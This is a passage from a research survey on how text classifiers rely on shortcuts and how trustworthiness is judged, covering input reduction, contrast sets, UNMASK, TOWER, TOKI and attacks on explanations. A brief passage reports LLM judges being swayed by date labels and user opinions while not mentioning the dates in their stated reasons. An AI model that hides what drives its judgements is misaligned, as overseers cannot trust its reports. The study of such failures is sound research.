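*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word from a text as long as the model's label stays the same. It estimates each word's importance by multiplying the gradient by the embedding, which is faster than deleting each word in turn, and recalculates after each removal. It also tries removing several of the least important words at each step, which leads to shorter reduced inputs.

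On SNLI, Feng and colleagues removed words only from the second sentence of each pair. The network kept its answer with an average of 1.5 words left. For questions about a paragraph or a picture, the average was 2.3 words. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the second was "Two man is dancing on the street". The network answered "contradiction" with 97.7% confidence. When only "dancing" was left, it gave the same answer with 70.6% confidence, although "dancing" agrees with the first sentence.

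People did much worse on the remnants than on the full sentences. Feng and colleagues used only pairs that the network had labelled correctly, so its accuracy on both versions was 100% by construction. The table gives crowd workers' accuracy on the same pairs.

| True label | Full second sentence | Remnant |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the first | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Contradicts the first | 76.2% | 60.6% |
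| Neither | 55.4% | 52.7% |

The workers still recognised many contradictions, perhaps because they saw the whole first sentence and a single word such as "sleeping" can contradict a description of someone running. But they had no clear preference between these remnants and the same number of words picked at random.

Input reduction shows that a remnant like "dancing" is enough for the label, but not that the classifier relied on it as a shortcut when it had the full sentence. Feng and colleagues attribute such remnants mainly to overconfidence. A network is not trained to be unsure about fragments, so it may give a confident answer to any of them. When they trained the SNLI network to be less certain about its remnants, the average remnant grew from 1.5 to 2.2 words and accuracy on full sentences did not change. However, a second network of a different design gave the same answer to 81.3%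 of a sample of these remnants. Patterns in the shared training data would explain this agreement better than the quirks of one network would.

Training a network on the fragments themselves avoids the problem of overconfidence. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained an LSTM on only the second sentence of each SNLI pair. It labelled 69% of pairs correctly, about twice the rate of random guessing. Since nobody can tell whether one sentence follows from another without seeing both, the second sentences must contain shortcuts. For instance, "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. A network can therefore learn these shortcuts, but one trained on both sentences may not rely on them.

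### Changing the meaning

One way to test whether a classifier responds to meaning is to make a small edit that changes a text's true label and leaves everything else alone. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that dataset builders write such edits for their own test texts. In one example, a classifier must decide whether an argument supports or opposes a claim. The claim is that school uniforms should be worn, and the argument is that they emphasise social divisions. Replacing "worn" with "banned" in the claim means that the argument now supports it. A classifier that relied only on the argument's tone would miss this change.

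A contrast set is a group of such edits around one original text. Gardner and colleagues count a classifier as consistent only if it labels every text in the set correctly. They call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" because those leave the true label unchanged. They wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, and the performance of leading models fell by up to 25%. Writing a thousand texts took one person about a week. The writers did not look at any model's answers, so their edits did not target any one model's weaknesses.

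Kaushik and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale by paying crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews without making unnecessary changes. One edit changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, and another put "thriller-drama" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. The table shows the accuracy of an LSTM on the original and rewritten reviews.

| Training reviews | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews |
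|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

Reliance on shortcuts would explain why the network did badly when it was trained on either set of reviews and tested on the other. If most reviews of horror films in the original collection were negative, then most of the rewritten ones are positive, because the workers changed the verdict and left the genre alone. A network trained on either set would learn a link between genre and verdict that is reversed in the other. In the combined set, each genre appears equally often with both labels, so genre no longer helps predict the label. Differences in style between the rewritten and original reviews may also have contributed. BERT lost less accuracy on the reviews, but on SNLI its accuracy fell by more than 30 points when workers had rewritten the first sentence.

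A review can be correctly rewritten in more than one way. When two workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 25%, and by 42% for the shortest reviews. A classifier might therefore respond to one worker's edit but not the other's.

Wang and Culotta tried to produce these edits automatically. For each word with a large weight in a word-counting classifier, they look for two sentences with opposite labels that are nearly the same apart from that word, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". If the match is close enough, they treat the word as a good reason for the label, replace it with an antonym throughout the training texts, and reverse the labels. The ordinary classifier was 10 to 37 percentage points less accurate on texts edited by people than on the originals. Adding the automatic edits to the training data raised accuracy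 by 12 to 25 points. When people chose the words instead, a list of about 50 worked roughly as well as 1,700 reviews rewritten by hand.

Swapping in antonyms is a crude way to edit a text because it does not always change the label, as the earlier antonym attacks showed. Gardner and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate better edits, since a program that can reliably edit a text so that its correct label changes usually has to be able to do the task already. Large language models can now do many of these tasks, and more recent work uses them to write the edits.

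### UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use language models both to suggest shortcuts and to edit them out. Their main experiment looks for shortcuts in MNLI, the collection of varied sentence pairs, and proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, for example whether the second sentence contains "not" or "never".
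2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs the faulty ones. The program then merges rules that are nearly the same, which cuts 625 suggestions to 172.
3. The program runs every rule on all the pairs and keeps those that go with a label more often than chance would explain, first on one part of the data and then again on another. It selects the ten highest-scoring rules.
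4. It looks at pairs that contain the cue but have a different label. If the classifier does not favour the cue's usual label there, the program drops the cue.
5. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove the cue while keeping the label. The program runs the rule again to check that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without being told the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
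6. The program compares the classifier's probability for the cue's usual label before and after the edit. It counts the cue as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

The odds ratio in step 3 measures how strongly a cue is linked to a label. A ratio of 3 means the odds of the label are three times as high when the cue is present as when it is absent. The table lists five of the ten cues, with the average change in BERT's probability after the edits.

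| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradicts | 3.35 | −6.7 points | BERT |
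| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row as evidence that a classifier may ignore a cue even if it is strongly tied to a label. But they had only 27 edited pairs for this cue, and the average change was about as large as for some cues they did confirm. They estimate that the test had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so it is safer to call the cue unconfirmed than unused. The three cues that failed only for RoBERTa are better evidence that a classifier may ignore such a cue. Their odds ratios were between 3.35 and 8.05, and the same edited pairs that lowered BERT's probabilities had little effect on RoBERTa's.

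The method also found no shortcuts among the cues it could test in two sets of film reviews, five in SST-2 and eight in IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the suggested cues were words like "terrible" and "superb", which are part of what makes a review positive or negative. BERT may still use "terrible" when it appears. The edit has to leave the review negative, so other negative phrases must remain or replace the word, and BERT can use those instead. The result suggests that BERT did not depend on particular sentiment words, at least in the one training run they tested.

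### How far to trust the edits

This test depends on the edits removing the cue and keeping the label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. The label was still right in 94 and the cue was gone in 98. Five of the six label errors were in MNLI pairs, and all five were borderline cases, such as an edit that softened "never" to "rarely".

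A 10% error rate on MNLI could matter because the measured effects are small. If a tenth of the edits turned a contradiction into something else, a perfect classifier would lower its probability for "contradiction" from nearly 100% to nearly 0% on those pairs. The average would then fall by almost 10 points even though the classifier used no shortcut. The real distortion is probably much smaller because the errors were slight. For the three cues that only BERT used, RoBERTa's predictions also stayed steady, so the edits probably did not change many labels.

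An edit may also leave part of the cue behind. In one MNLI pair, the first sentence said that Nepalese temples may take the form of a pagoda, and the second said that they may not, because "no one" knows the style. GPT-4o rewrote the second sentence to say that temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The rule for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the program recorded the negation as removed. If a classifier treats "cannot" as a sign of contradiction, its output would hardly change after this edit, and the test would understate its reliance on negation.

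The same edit removed four of the ten cues at once, which is common because the rules overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the change in probability results from the whole edit and may be larger than the effect of any one cue. They also acknowledge that the edits can't hold every other property of the text constant, and that the method can find only shortcuts that someone could write as an exact rule. It therefore can't detect shortcuts based on topic, style or tone, although a classifier could rely on any of them.

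### Using the cues to retrain a classifier

Once the shortcuts are written as rules, a developer can use them in training without asking people to mark examples. In the version that worked best on MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava train BERT together with a small model whose only input is the cues, so BERT gains little by learning what the cues already predict. The two researchers also give more weight to rare combinations of cue and label.

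They tested the retrained models on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading sign that one sentence follows from the other. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", though the words are the same. After normal training, BERT classified nearly every pair as "follows" and was 52.4% accurate. Retraining raised its accuracy by 12.58 points to 65.0%, and lowered accuracy on MNLI itself by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained about 4 points.

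The search for cues accounts for only part of this gain. Similar retraining with a simple list of single words associated with each label brought BERT to 60.5% on HANS, compared with 63.8% with the UNMASK cues, though the 60.5% comes from only one training run. UNMASK's advantage was clearer for toxic comments, where the word list contained only insults, while UNMASK also found rules for mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation. Ravuru and Srivastava used these rules to balance the training data, which raised BERT's accuracy on its worst group of comments from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work that used human labels for the groups had reached 70.1%.

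They also ran the first three steps on RewardBench2, a collection of language model answers in which some are marked as preferred. Developers use such data to evaluate reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In the mathematics questions, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 with the preferred answer. For some requests involving personal information, a refusal phrase had an odds ratio of 161. But they did not test any reward models, so these are patterns in the data that a model might learn. Some may not be shortcuts, because a refusal can be the right answer to a request for someone's private details.

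### Language models as classifiers

Developers can now classify texts by asking a large language model for the label, without training it on the task. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small open-weight models this way in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. In one task, the model had to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. The researchers added a sentence at the end in which the user said the solution was correct, incorrect or that they were unsure. In the test set, these opinions tended to be wrong.

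Matton and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen correct solution higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models averaged 0.113, so they usually ranked the incorrect solution higher. Running each problem with all three opinions and averaging the results raised the AUROC to 0.609. Deleting the opinion instead gave 0.619. The models could therefore judge the solutions to some extent, but the user's opinion had a larger effect on their scores.

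They also work out how much a shortcut should shift a prediction. Suppose the cue and the relevant content are independent among texts with the same label. A model that has learned its training data perfectly then gives a text with cue s the log-odds

log-odds from the content + λ(s), where λ(s) = log [P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)].

In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models on data in which one of the opinions appeared with 95% of the solutions that had one label and 5% of those that had the other. Its λ therefore has a magnitude of 2.9, and the λ of the other two opinions has the same magnitude but the opposite sign. If the content leaves the answer at 50%, changing the opinion can move the prediction from 5% to 95%. The difference between the two predictions measures the strength of the shortcut, and the tester can calculate it without knowing the true label.

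How much a model relies on a cue varies with the task. The same models, without fine-tuning, classified biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals. Averaging over versions of each biography with the person's gender changed raised the AUROC only from 0.762 to 0.792.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose the better of two answers and added cues to the answers. They labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. On creative writing, the difference for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. Most of the models never mentioned the dates in the reasons they wrote. The models in both studies are weak by current standards, so newer ones may respond differently to the same cues.

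### Is trustworthiness only robustness to more changes?

All these tests edit a text and look at the classifier's outputs. One could therefore argue that a prediction's trustworthiness is just its robustness to a wide enough set of changes.

Since some of these edits change the true label, robustness can no longer mean that the prediction stays the same. The condition would have to be

f(x′) = O(x′) for every x′ in W(x),

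where O(x′) is the true label of the edited text and W(x) is the wider set. The consistency measure of Gardner and colleagues checks this condition on a small sample from W(x). A classifier that always gives the same answer fails it, and so does the one that relied on "back" and "through", as long as W(x) includes versions without those words. If W(x) contained every possible text, a classifier that met the condition would never make a mistake, and it would be hard to say what was wrong with its reasons.

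One reply to the objection is that somebody has to know which cue to vary. Matton and colleagues assume that the shortcut and its possible values are known, and UNMASK depends on a language model to guess them. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can reveal a failure but never confirm that a classifier is right everywhere around a text, because nobody can write all the edits. These obstacles are serious in practice, but they show only that wide robustness is hard to test. A classifier might be robust over W(x) even if nobody could list the members of W(x).

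When GPT-4o removed words like "idiot" and "stupid" from toxic comments but kept the comments toxic in other ways, BERT's probability for "toxic" fell by 66.8 points, the largest effect of any cue. BERT evidently misses much of the toxicity that does not involve such words, so it would fail on many texts in W(x). But an insult is a good reason to call the original comment toxic. A prediction that rests on it is correct and justified, and therefore trustworthy in the narrow sense, even though it is not robust to the wider set of changes. So wide robustness is not necessary for a prediction to rest on good reasons, though it may be sufficient.

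The outputs also do not show whether relying on a cue is justified. Removing mentions of sexual orientation lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 49.4 points, and removing insults had the same kind of effect. Ravuru and Srivastava list both cues as spurious, but most people would call only insults a good reason to label a text toxic. The case is less clear for the dates on the answers, which Marioriyad and colleagues treat as irrelevant. A judge that can't check the facts might reasonably prefer the more recent answer to a scientific question, but the same preference is much harder to defend in creative writing.

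Kaushik and colleagues suggest calling an association spurious if changing the cue would not affect whether the label applies. To use this definition, someone has to know what the label means and decide what counts towards it.

Whoever labels the edited texts has to make this decision, so O(x′) already contains it. The wider form of robustness therefore depends on a judgement about reasons and cannot replace it. Synonym tests also require judgement, but usually an easier one. A tester can often tell that "film" and "movie" mean the same without deciding whether either word is a good reason to call a review positive.

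## Judging the reasons from an explanation

Someone has to suspect a cue before they can test it by editing it. An attribution lists the words that mattered for a prediction, so a reader can judge whether they are good reasons for the label without suspecting a particular cue first. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with the newsgroup posts, but nobody has time to read the explanations of thousands of predictions. A trustworthiness oracle is a procedure that makes the judgement instead. It takes a correct prediction with its attribution and returns "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy". Two automatic oracles for text classifiers, TOWER and TOKI, are both based on the hypothesis that the words behind a well-founded prediction are related in meaning to the predicted class.

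### TOWER and the class name

Cho and colleagues built TOWER, which runs LIME on a correct prediction and keeps the five or ten words that contribute most to the label. It then compares each word with the name of the class using word embeddings, in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. In one set of embeddings, "post" has a similarity of 0.054 to "Christianity" and 0.065 to "atheism", so TOWER would treat it as unrelated to both.

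TOWER uses five embedding methods, each with its own cut-off. The cut-off is the score that best separates 32,000 pairs of synonyms from 32,000 random pairs. Words that score close to it can count as "undefined". TOWER then combines the results for individual words into a verdict. Cho and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, including a rule that one related word is enough.

They had no labelled predictions to help them choose among 96 configurations, so they trained about 1,600 simple classifiers on increasingly noisy data, assuming that noise gives a classifier worse reasons. For one kind of noise, they planted a shortcut by adding an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to texts of one class, with a different sentence for each class. As the share of altered texts rose, TOWER's trustworthiness score fell for all 20 combinations of dataset and classifier type. Deleting random words from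 the training texts usually made little difference to the score, which is reasonable because it gives the classifier no new bad reasons to learn.

TOWER did much worse against human judgement. Two researchers read each text, guessed its class, and then judged LIME's top ten words, and a third settled disagreements. They rated 293 of 328 predictions as trustworthy, 21 as untrustworthy and 14 as undefined. TOWER matched their ratings in 130 cases (40%), while labelling every prediction trustworthy would have matched 293 (89%). TOWER found 48% of the untrustworthy predictions, but only 14% of the predictions it rejected were untrustworthy.

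In 63 cases, TOWER's verdict was the opposite of the researchers'. About half of these involved reviews, where the classes are "positive" and "negative". "Boring" is a very good reason to call a review negative, but people rarely use it in the same contexts as the word "negative". Cho and colleagues conclude that general class names are harder to relate to anything, and suggest using a longer description of the class. They also doubt that noise was a good substitute for real flaws. The planted sentences were unrelated to the class, and this is the only kind of flaw TOWER can detect.

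### TOKI and its keywords

Three of TOWER's four developers also worked on TOKI, which Nguyen Tung and colleagues introduced a year later. It compares words with a list of keywords instead of the class name alone. "Extension", for example, may not be close to "computer", but it is close to "file", which is. TOKI builds a list for each class as follows:

1. Run LIME on the training texts that the classifier correctly assigns to the class.
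2. Pool the words from these explanations and average each word's importance.
3. Group the pooled words into clusters with similar embeddings.
4. Compare each cluster's average vector with the class name. If the similarity reaches a cut-off, every word in the cluster becomes a keyword.

To judge a new prediction, TOKI takes LIME's top words w_i with their importance scores s_i. It sets r(w_i) to 1 if the most similar word in the pool is a keyword, and to 0 otherwise. The prediction is trustworthy if

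Σ s_i·r(w_i) ≥ Σ s_i·(1 − r(w_i)),

so the related words must carry at least as much importance as the unrelated ones. Six embedding methods vote on which words are keywords and which are related.

Here is an example with invented figures. A news classifier has a class named "sports", and the pool for that class contains "goal", "coach", "match", "Reuters" and "Monday". The first three words form a cluster whose similarity to "sports" is 0.48, and the other two form one with a similarity of 0.12. If the cut-off is 0.3, only "goal", "coach" and "match" become keywords. LIME then explains a new prediction of "sports":

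| Word | Importance | Most similar pooled word | Related? |
|---|---|---|---|
| striker | 0.22 | goal | Yes |
| Tuesday | 0.18 | Monday | No |
| goal | 0.13 | goal | Yes |
| Reuters | 0.10 | Reuters | No |

The related words add up to 0.35 and the unrelated ones to 0.28, so TOKI classifies the prediction as trustworthy. But a weekday and a news agency account for 44% of the importance, and the label might well change without them. If "Tuesday" had scored 0.26, the unrelated words would have added up to 0.36, and TOKI would have classified the prediction as untrustworthy. TOKI also has to match every word to one in the pool, even an unfamiliar name that resembles none of them.

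### How often TOKI agrees with people

Nguyen Tung and colleagues tested TOKI on about 8,000 correct predictions, of which 86% counted as trustworthy. The labels came from people, but in several different ways:

- For 358 film reviews and newsgroup posts, crowd workers saw the text with the explanation's top words highlighted and guessed the classifier's answer. A confident correct guess made the prediction trustworthy. A confident wrong guess or an unconfident correct one made it untrustworthy.
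- For 1,945 posts about mental health and 3,306 posts labelled for hate speech, annotators had already marked the words that justify the label. A prediction was trustworthy if at least half of the explanation's top ten words were among them.
- For 2,232 reports from software projects, which the classifier sorted into bugs and other issues, reviewers had scored whether the explanation's words were related to the prediction and unambiguous.
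- For 245 texts from six other collections, including Amazon and IMDB reviews, three trained annotators judged LIME's explanations directly.

As a baseline, Nguyen Tung and colleagues counted a prediction as trustworthy if the classifier's confidence in it was at least 0.9. The table compares this rule with TOKI. Specificity is the share of untrustworthy predictions that a method detects. The second column gives the accuracy of always answering "trustworthy", calculated from the number of labels of each kind.

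| Predictions | Always "trustworthy": accuracy | Confidence: accuracy | Confidence: specificity | TOKI: accuracy | TOKI: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films and newsgroups | 86.9% | 77.1% | 34.0% | 93.0% | 63.8% |
| Mental health | 62.0% | 61.5% | 73.2% | 87.8% | 77.5% |
| Hate speech | 90.8% | 64.0% | 60.5% | 93.3% | 66.1% |
| Software issues | 98.0% | 94.4% | 20.0% | 95.8% | 68.9% |
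| Six other collections | 92.2% | 86.1% | 10.5% | 92.2% | 73.7% |

TOKI did better than confidence on every set, but accuracy is a poor measure when most predictions are trustworthy. On the software issues, always answering "trustworthy" was more accurate than TOKI, and on the last set the two were equally accurate. Specificity is more informative, and it shows that TOKI missed between 22% and 36% of the untrustworthy predictions.

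The same figures show that when TOKI rejected a prediction, it was right about 89% of the time for the mental health posts and 63% for hate speech, but only 28% for the software issues. A developer who read the rejected software predictions would therefore find mostly false alarms. They would still find untrustworthy predictions much faster than by reading at random, since only 2% of all the software predictions were untrustworthy.

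The paper's abstract reports "142% higher accuracy" for TOKI than for the baseline, but these results do not support that figure. The relative gains range from 1.5% to 46%, with the largest for hate speech. One of the paper's G-means is also wrong. The G-mean is the square root of specificity times sensitivity, where sensitivity is the share of trustworthy predictions that a method recognises. For the confidence baseline on the software issues, the paper reports 0.312, but √(0.959 × 0.200) is 0.438. TOKI's G-mean of 0.815 is therefore 86% higher than the baseline's, not 161% higher as the printed score implies.

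Without the keywords, TOKI compares words directly with the class name, much as TOWER does, and its accuracy on hate speech falls to 10.3% because it rejects nearly everything. Nguyen Tung and colleagues chose the distance at which they separate clusters by looking at results on the benchmark itself. This may make TOKI look slightly better than it is, though they found that the best value varied little between the datasets. They set the confidence threshold in the same way.

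TOKI is described as light enough to monitor a classifier in use, but with LIME it took 5.4 days on a laptop to judge the hate speech predictions, or about 140 seconds each. Explanations based on deleting one word at a time reduced this to 1.5 seconds each, with an accuracy of 85.5%.

Confidence is a poor sign of whether a prediction is trustworthy. Among predictions with a probability of at least 0.8, between 2% and 29% were untrustworthy, depending on the set. Among less confident predictions, between 51% and 92% were trustworthy. A classifier's confidence reflects how strongly its cues point to a label, so a header that almost always appears with one class in training can make it as confident as good evidence would.

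### What the labels measure

For the mental health and hate speech posts, a label depends on the overlap between an explanation and the words that people marked. A different explanation of the same prediction can therefore change the label. Nguyen Tung and colleagues also ran TOKI with gradient explanations, and their results make it possible to estimate how many predictions then counted as trustworthy. If this share is p, then

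accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity.

With gradients, the equation for hate speech is 0.684 = 0.385p + 0.785(1 − p), so p is about 25%, down from 91% with LIME. For the mental health posts, p rose from 62% with LIME to about 82% with gradients. The classifiers and their reasons were the same under both methods, so at least one of the two labels must often be wrong about what the classifier used.

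Nguyen Tung and colleagues acknowledge that explanations may be unfaithful and say they used three explanation methods to assess this. But on these two sets, they compared each method with labels that depended on its own explanations. If LIME lists good words that the classifier did not use, the label will be "trustworthy", TOKI will probably agree, and the benchmark will count this as a success. They also recognise that these labels are indirect, so they collected the last set of 245, whose annotators judged the explanations directly. However, those annotators also had to take LIME's word lists as given.

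### An attack that uses the word pools

Alongside TOKI, Nguyen Tung and colleagues developed an attack that takes its substitutes from the word pools. It replaces keywords with similar words that have a low average importance, and unrelated words with similar words that have a high importance for another class. On Amazon reviews, it succeeded nearly twice as often as A2T and replaced an average of 6.0 words, compared with 7.3 for A2T. On IMDB reviews, its success rate was 80.0%, compared with 65.0% for A2T. But there was almost no difference between the two attacks on the simple networks that classified the film reviews and newsgroup posts shown to crowd workers.

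This suggests that trustworthiness and robustness overlap, since the information used to judge a classifier's reasons also helps to find synonyms that change its label. The amount of overlap is harder to determine, because an attack can succeed without exposing a shortcut. In a review that described a film as "banal in its message", the guided attack replaced "banal" with "insipid", and the label changed to positive. "Banal" was a good reason for the original label, and the classifier's mistake was in how it treated "insipid".

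Nguyen Tung and colleagues do not report whether the attack succeeds more often on untrustworthy predictions than on trustworthy ones, which would be a direct test. Across three of their datasets, the attack succeeded more often where more predictions were untrustworthy. The attack's success rate and the share of untrustworthy predictions were both lowest for software issues, at 22% and 2%, higher for hate speech and highest for mental health. But these are different classifiers with different tasks, and the mental health classifier was right on only 40% of texts, which may be why it was so easy to attack.

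### Related words that are not good reasons

A word can be closely related to a class without being a reason for it. Writers often mention religious and ethnic groups when they discuss hatred, so the names of these groups may be close to "hate" in an embedding. They could then be clustered with slurs and become keywords. If a classifier correctly labelled a hateful post because the post named such a group, TOKI would rate the prediction as trustworthy, even though the classifier might also flag harmless posts that mention the group. BERT relies on mentions of sexual orientation in this way when it labels comments as toxic. The benchmark may not reveal the problem, because annotators who mark what makes a post hateful may well mark the name of its target too.

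Antonyms are another difficulty. Nguyen Tung and colleagues adopt a definition of relatedness that includes antonyms such as "hot" and "cold". They also note that GloVe, one of TOKI's six embedding methods, treats "expensive" as similar to "cheaper". TOKI could therefore count "excellent" as related to "negative", and might judge a negative label based on that word trustworthy.

The test can also reject good reasons. "Refund" has little to do with the word "negative", but is often a fair sign of an unhappy customer. For a class such as "normal", which the hate speech data uses for harmless posts, it is hard to say which words would be related. TOKI's keywords help only if the good reasons fall into a cluster close enough to the class name.

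These methods also lose most of the context around a word. In "not good", the two words together are a reason for a negative label, but LIME scores them separately and TOWER evaluates each one alone. Cho and colleagues list this as something to improve. TOKI includes embedding methods that can represent a word differently in different sentences, but its pool stores a single average importance for each word. A word that is a good reason in one context and a bad one in another therefore gets the same score in both.

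### Explanations that change while the label stays the same

Cho and colleagues say LIME's good performance makes it reasonable to assume that it is faithful, and Nguyen Tung and colleagues cite earlier work that found it faithful. Bastings and colleagues' experiments with planted markers only partly support this, because LIME missed many of the markers when the label depended on two of them.

LIME also removes words at random, so two runs on the same text can produce different lists. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, counts this instability among the method's main problems, and *ABLE* (2025) names several variants that choose the altered copies more carefully. Nguyen Tung and colleagues ran their experiments ten times and reported averages, which do not show how many individual verdicts changed between runs.

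An attacker can also change an explanation on purpose. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, introduced a program that works much like TextFooler but has the opposite goal for the label. It blanks out each word to see how much the attribution changes, and starts with the word that matters most. For each word, it tries up to 15 near synonyms and keeps the one that changes the attribution most, as long as the predicted label stays the same. If A(s) is the attribution for a text s, the program looks for an altered text s′ that maximises

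d(A(s′), A(s)), subject to f(s′) = f(s),

where d is large when the correlation between the two attributions is low. In one film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" reduced the correlation to 0.18, while the classifier remained just as confident in its label.

The program substantially changed gradient, integrated-gradient and attention explanations on five datasets, but Ivankay and colleagues did not test it on LIME. Some of its substitutions also changed the text's meaning. In a news item about a military base, it replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", which gives a classifier a legitimate reason to weigh the words differently. A follow-up, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022), proposed a measure that accounts for both how noticeable the edit is and how much the explanation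 changes.

They argue that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives very different explanations for similar texts that receive the same prediction. But the classifier may have used different words after the substitution, in which case a faithful explanation should change. Chen and Ji interpreted their example of "clever" and "cinema" this way, as a fault in the model. Attacking explanations cannot show which view is right, because the attacker changes the text and sees only the label and the attribution. Differences between two LIME runs on an identical text are easier to interpret, because neither the classifier nor its input has changed.

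How unstable an explanation appears also depends on how one measures the change. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) points out that an attack on an explanation has no natural end point, whereas an attack on a label succeeds when the label changes. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared nine measures of similarity between two LIME explanations. In one description of heartburn, they replaced "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked". The similarity between the explanations before and after these changes ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure.

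One of these measures, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words that two lists share by the number of different words in both. It treats "vomit" and "puked" as a complete mismatch. On short descriptions of symptoms, Burger and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it reduced the similarity to 50%. By the Jaccard index, 98% of attacks succeeded, but only 8% did once synonyms counted as partial matches. Under a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, the rate was 24% with or without credit for synonyms. Much of the reported fragility may therefore come from the attack's substituted words appearing in the explanation. This problem matters less for TOKI, since "puked" would probably be close to the same keywords as "vomit".

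Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested random edits instead of attacks. They ranked words by importance by deleting each one in turn, then made typos, replaced words with synonyms, deleted or shuffled words, or translated the text into German and back. BERT and RoBERTa kept their labels in at least 99% of cases, but when the label stayed the same, the most important word changed about 47% of the time. When the researchers used such classifiers to screen personnel and financial records, auditors objected that correcting a typo could change the reason given for a warning.

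Synonym replacement changed BERT's and RoBERTa's top word only about 3% of the time, compared with 83% for word deletion and 69% for shuffling. Some of the changes from deletion are unavoidable, because deletion sometimes removes the top word itself. In a small comparison on film reviews, LIME's top word changed in 74% of cases, compared with 59% for the method that ranks words by deleting them one at a time.

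Larger language models did much better. For the largest, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, the top word changed in only 8% of cases. This may partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues handled ties, which they resolved by a fixed rule such as choosing the leftmost word. If a model is so confident that no single deletion changes its probability, every word ties, and the explanation will look stable although it contains no information. They checked that the difference between models remained when the label stayed the same, but this does not rule out such ties. They also warn that an explanation can be "stably misleading", so a stable verdict from an oracle may still be wrong.

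Attributions can even be wrong about the direction of an effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores from SHAP, another widely used method, with the effects of directly changing features inside a language model. The scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and almost none with their direction. These figures may not carry over to text explanations, because the features were internal ones and not words. But an oracle that adds up importance scores relies on them to show whether each word counted for or against a label.

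### Looking inside the classifier

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, looked for a shortcut in the classifier's internal calculations instead. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Although only 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, accuracy fell by an average of 33 points on test reviews containing the name associated with the wrong label.

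Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. These heads picked up the name and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. To check this, the researchers gave the model positive reviews with a neutral name, but replaced this pathway's values with those it had produced for the "negative" actor. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the actor's name was in the text. The pathway therefore accounts for a little over half of the shortcut's effect.

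Their attribution method traces the decisions of such heads back to individual words. Because they had intervened on the heads directly, they had better evidence that the heads mattered than a list of words from LIME would provide. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a classifier may not have. It also shows only what the model used, so someone still has to decide that an actor's name is a bad reason for a prediction.

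### Choosing the reasons before the prediction

Another approach builds the explanation into the classifier. In rationalisation, a generator network selects part of the text, and a predictor network receives only that part. The words the generator leaves out cannot influence the predictor, so the selection is a faithful account of what the predictor used.

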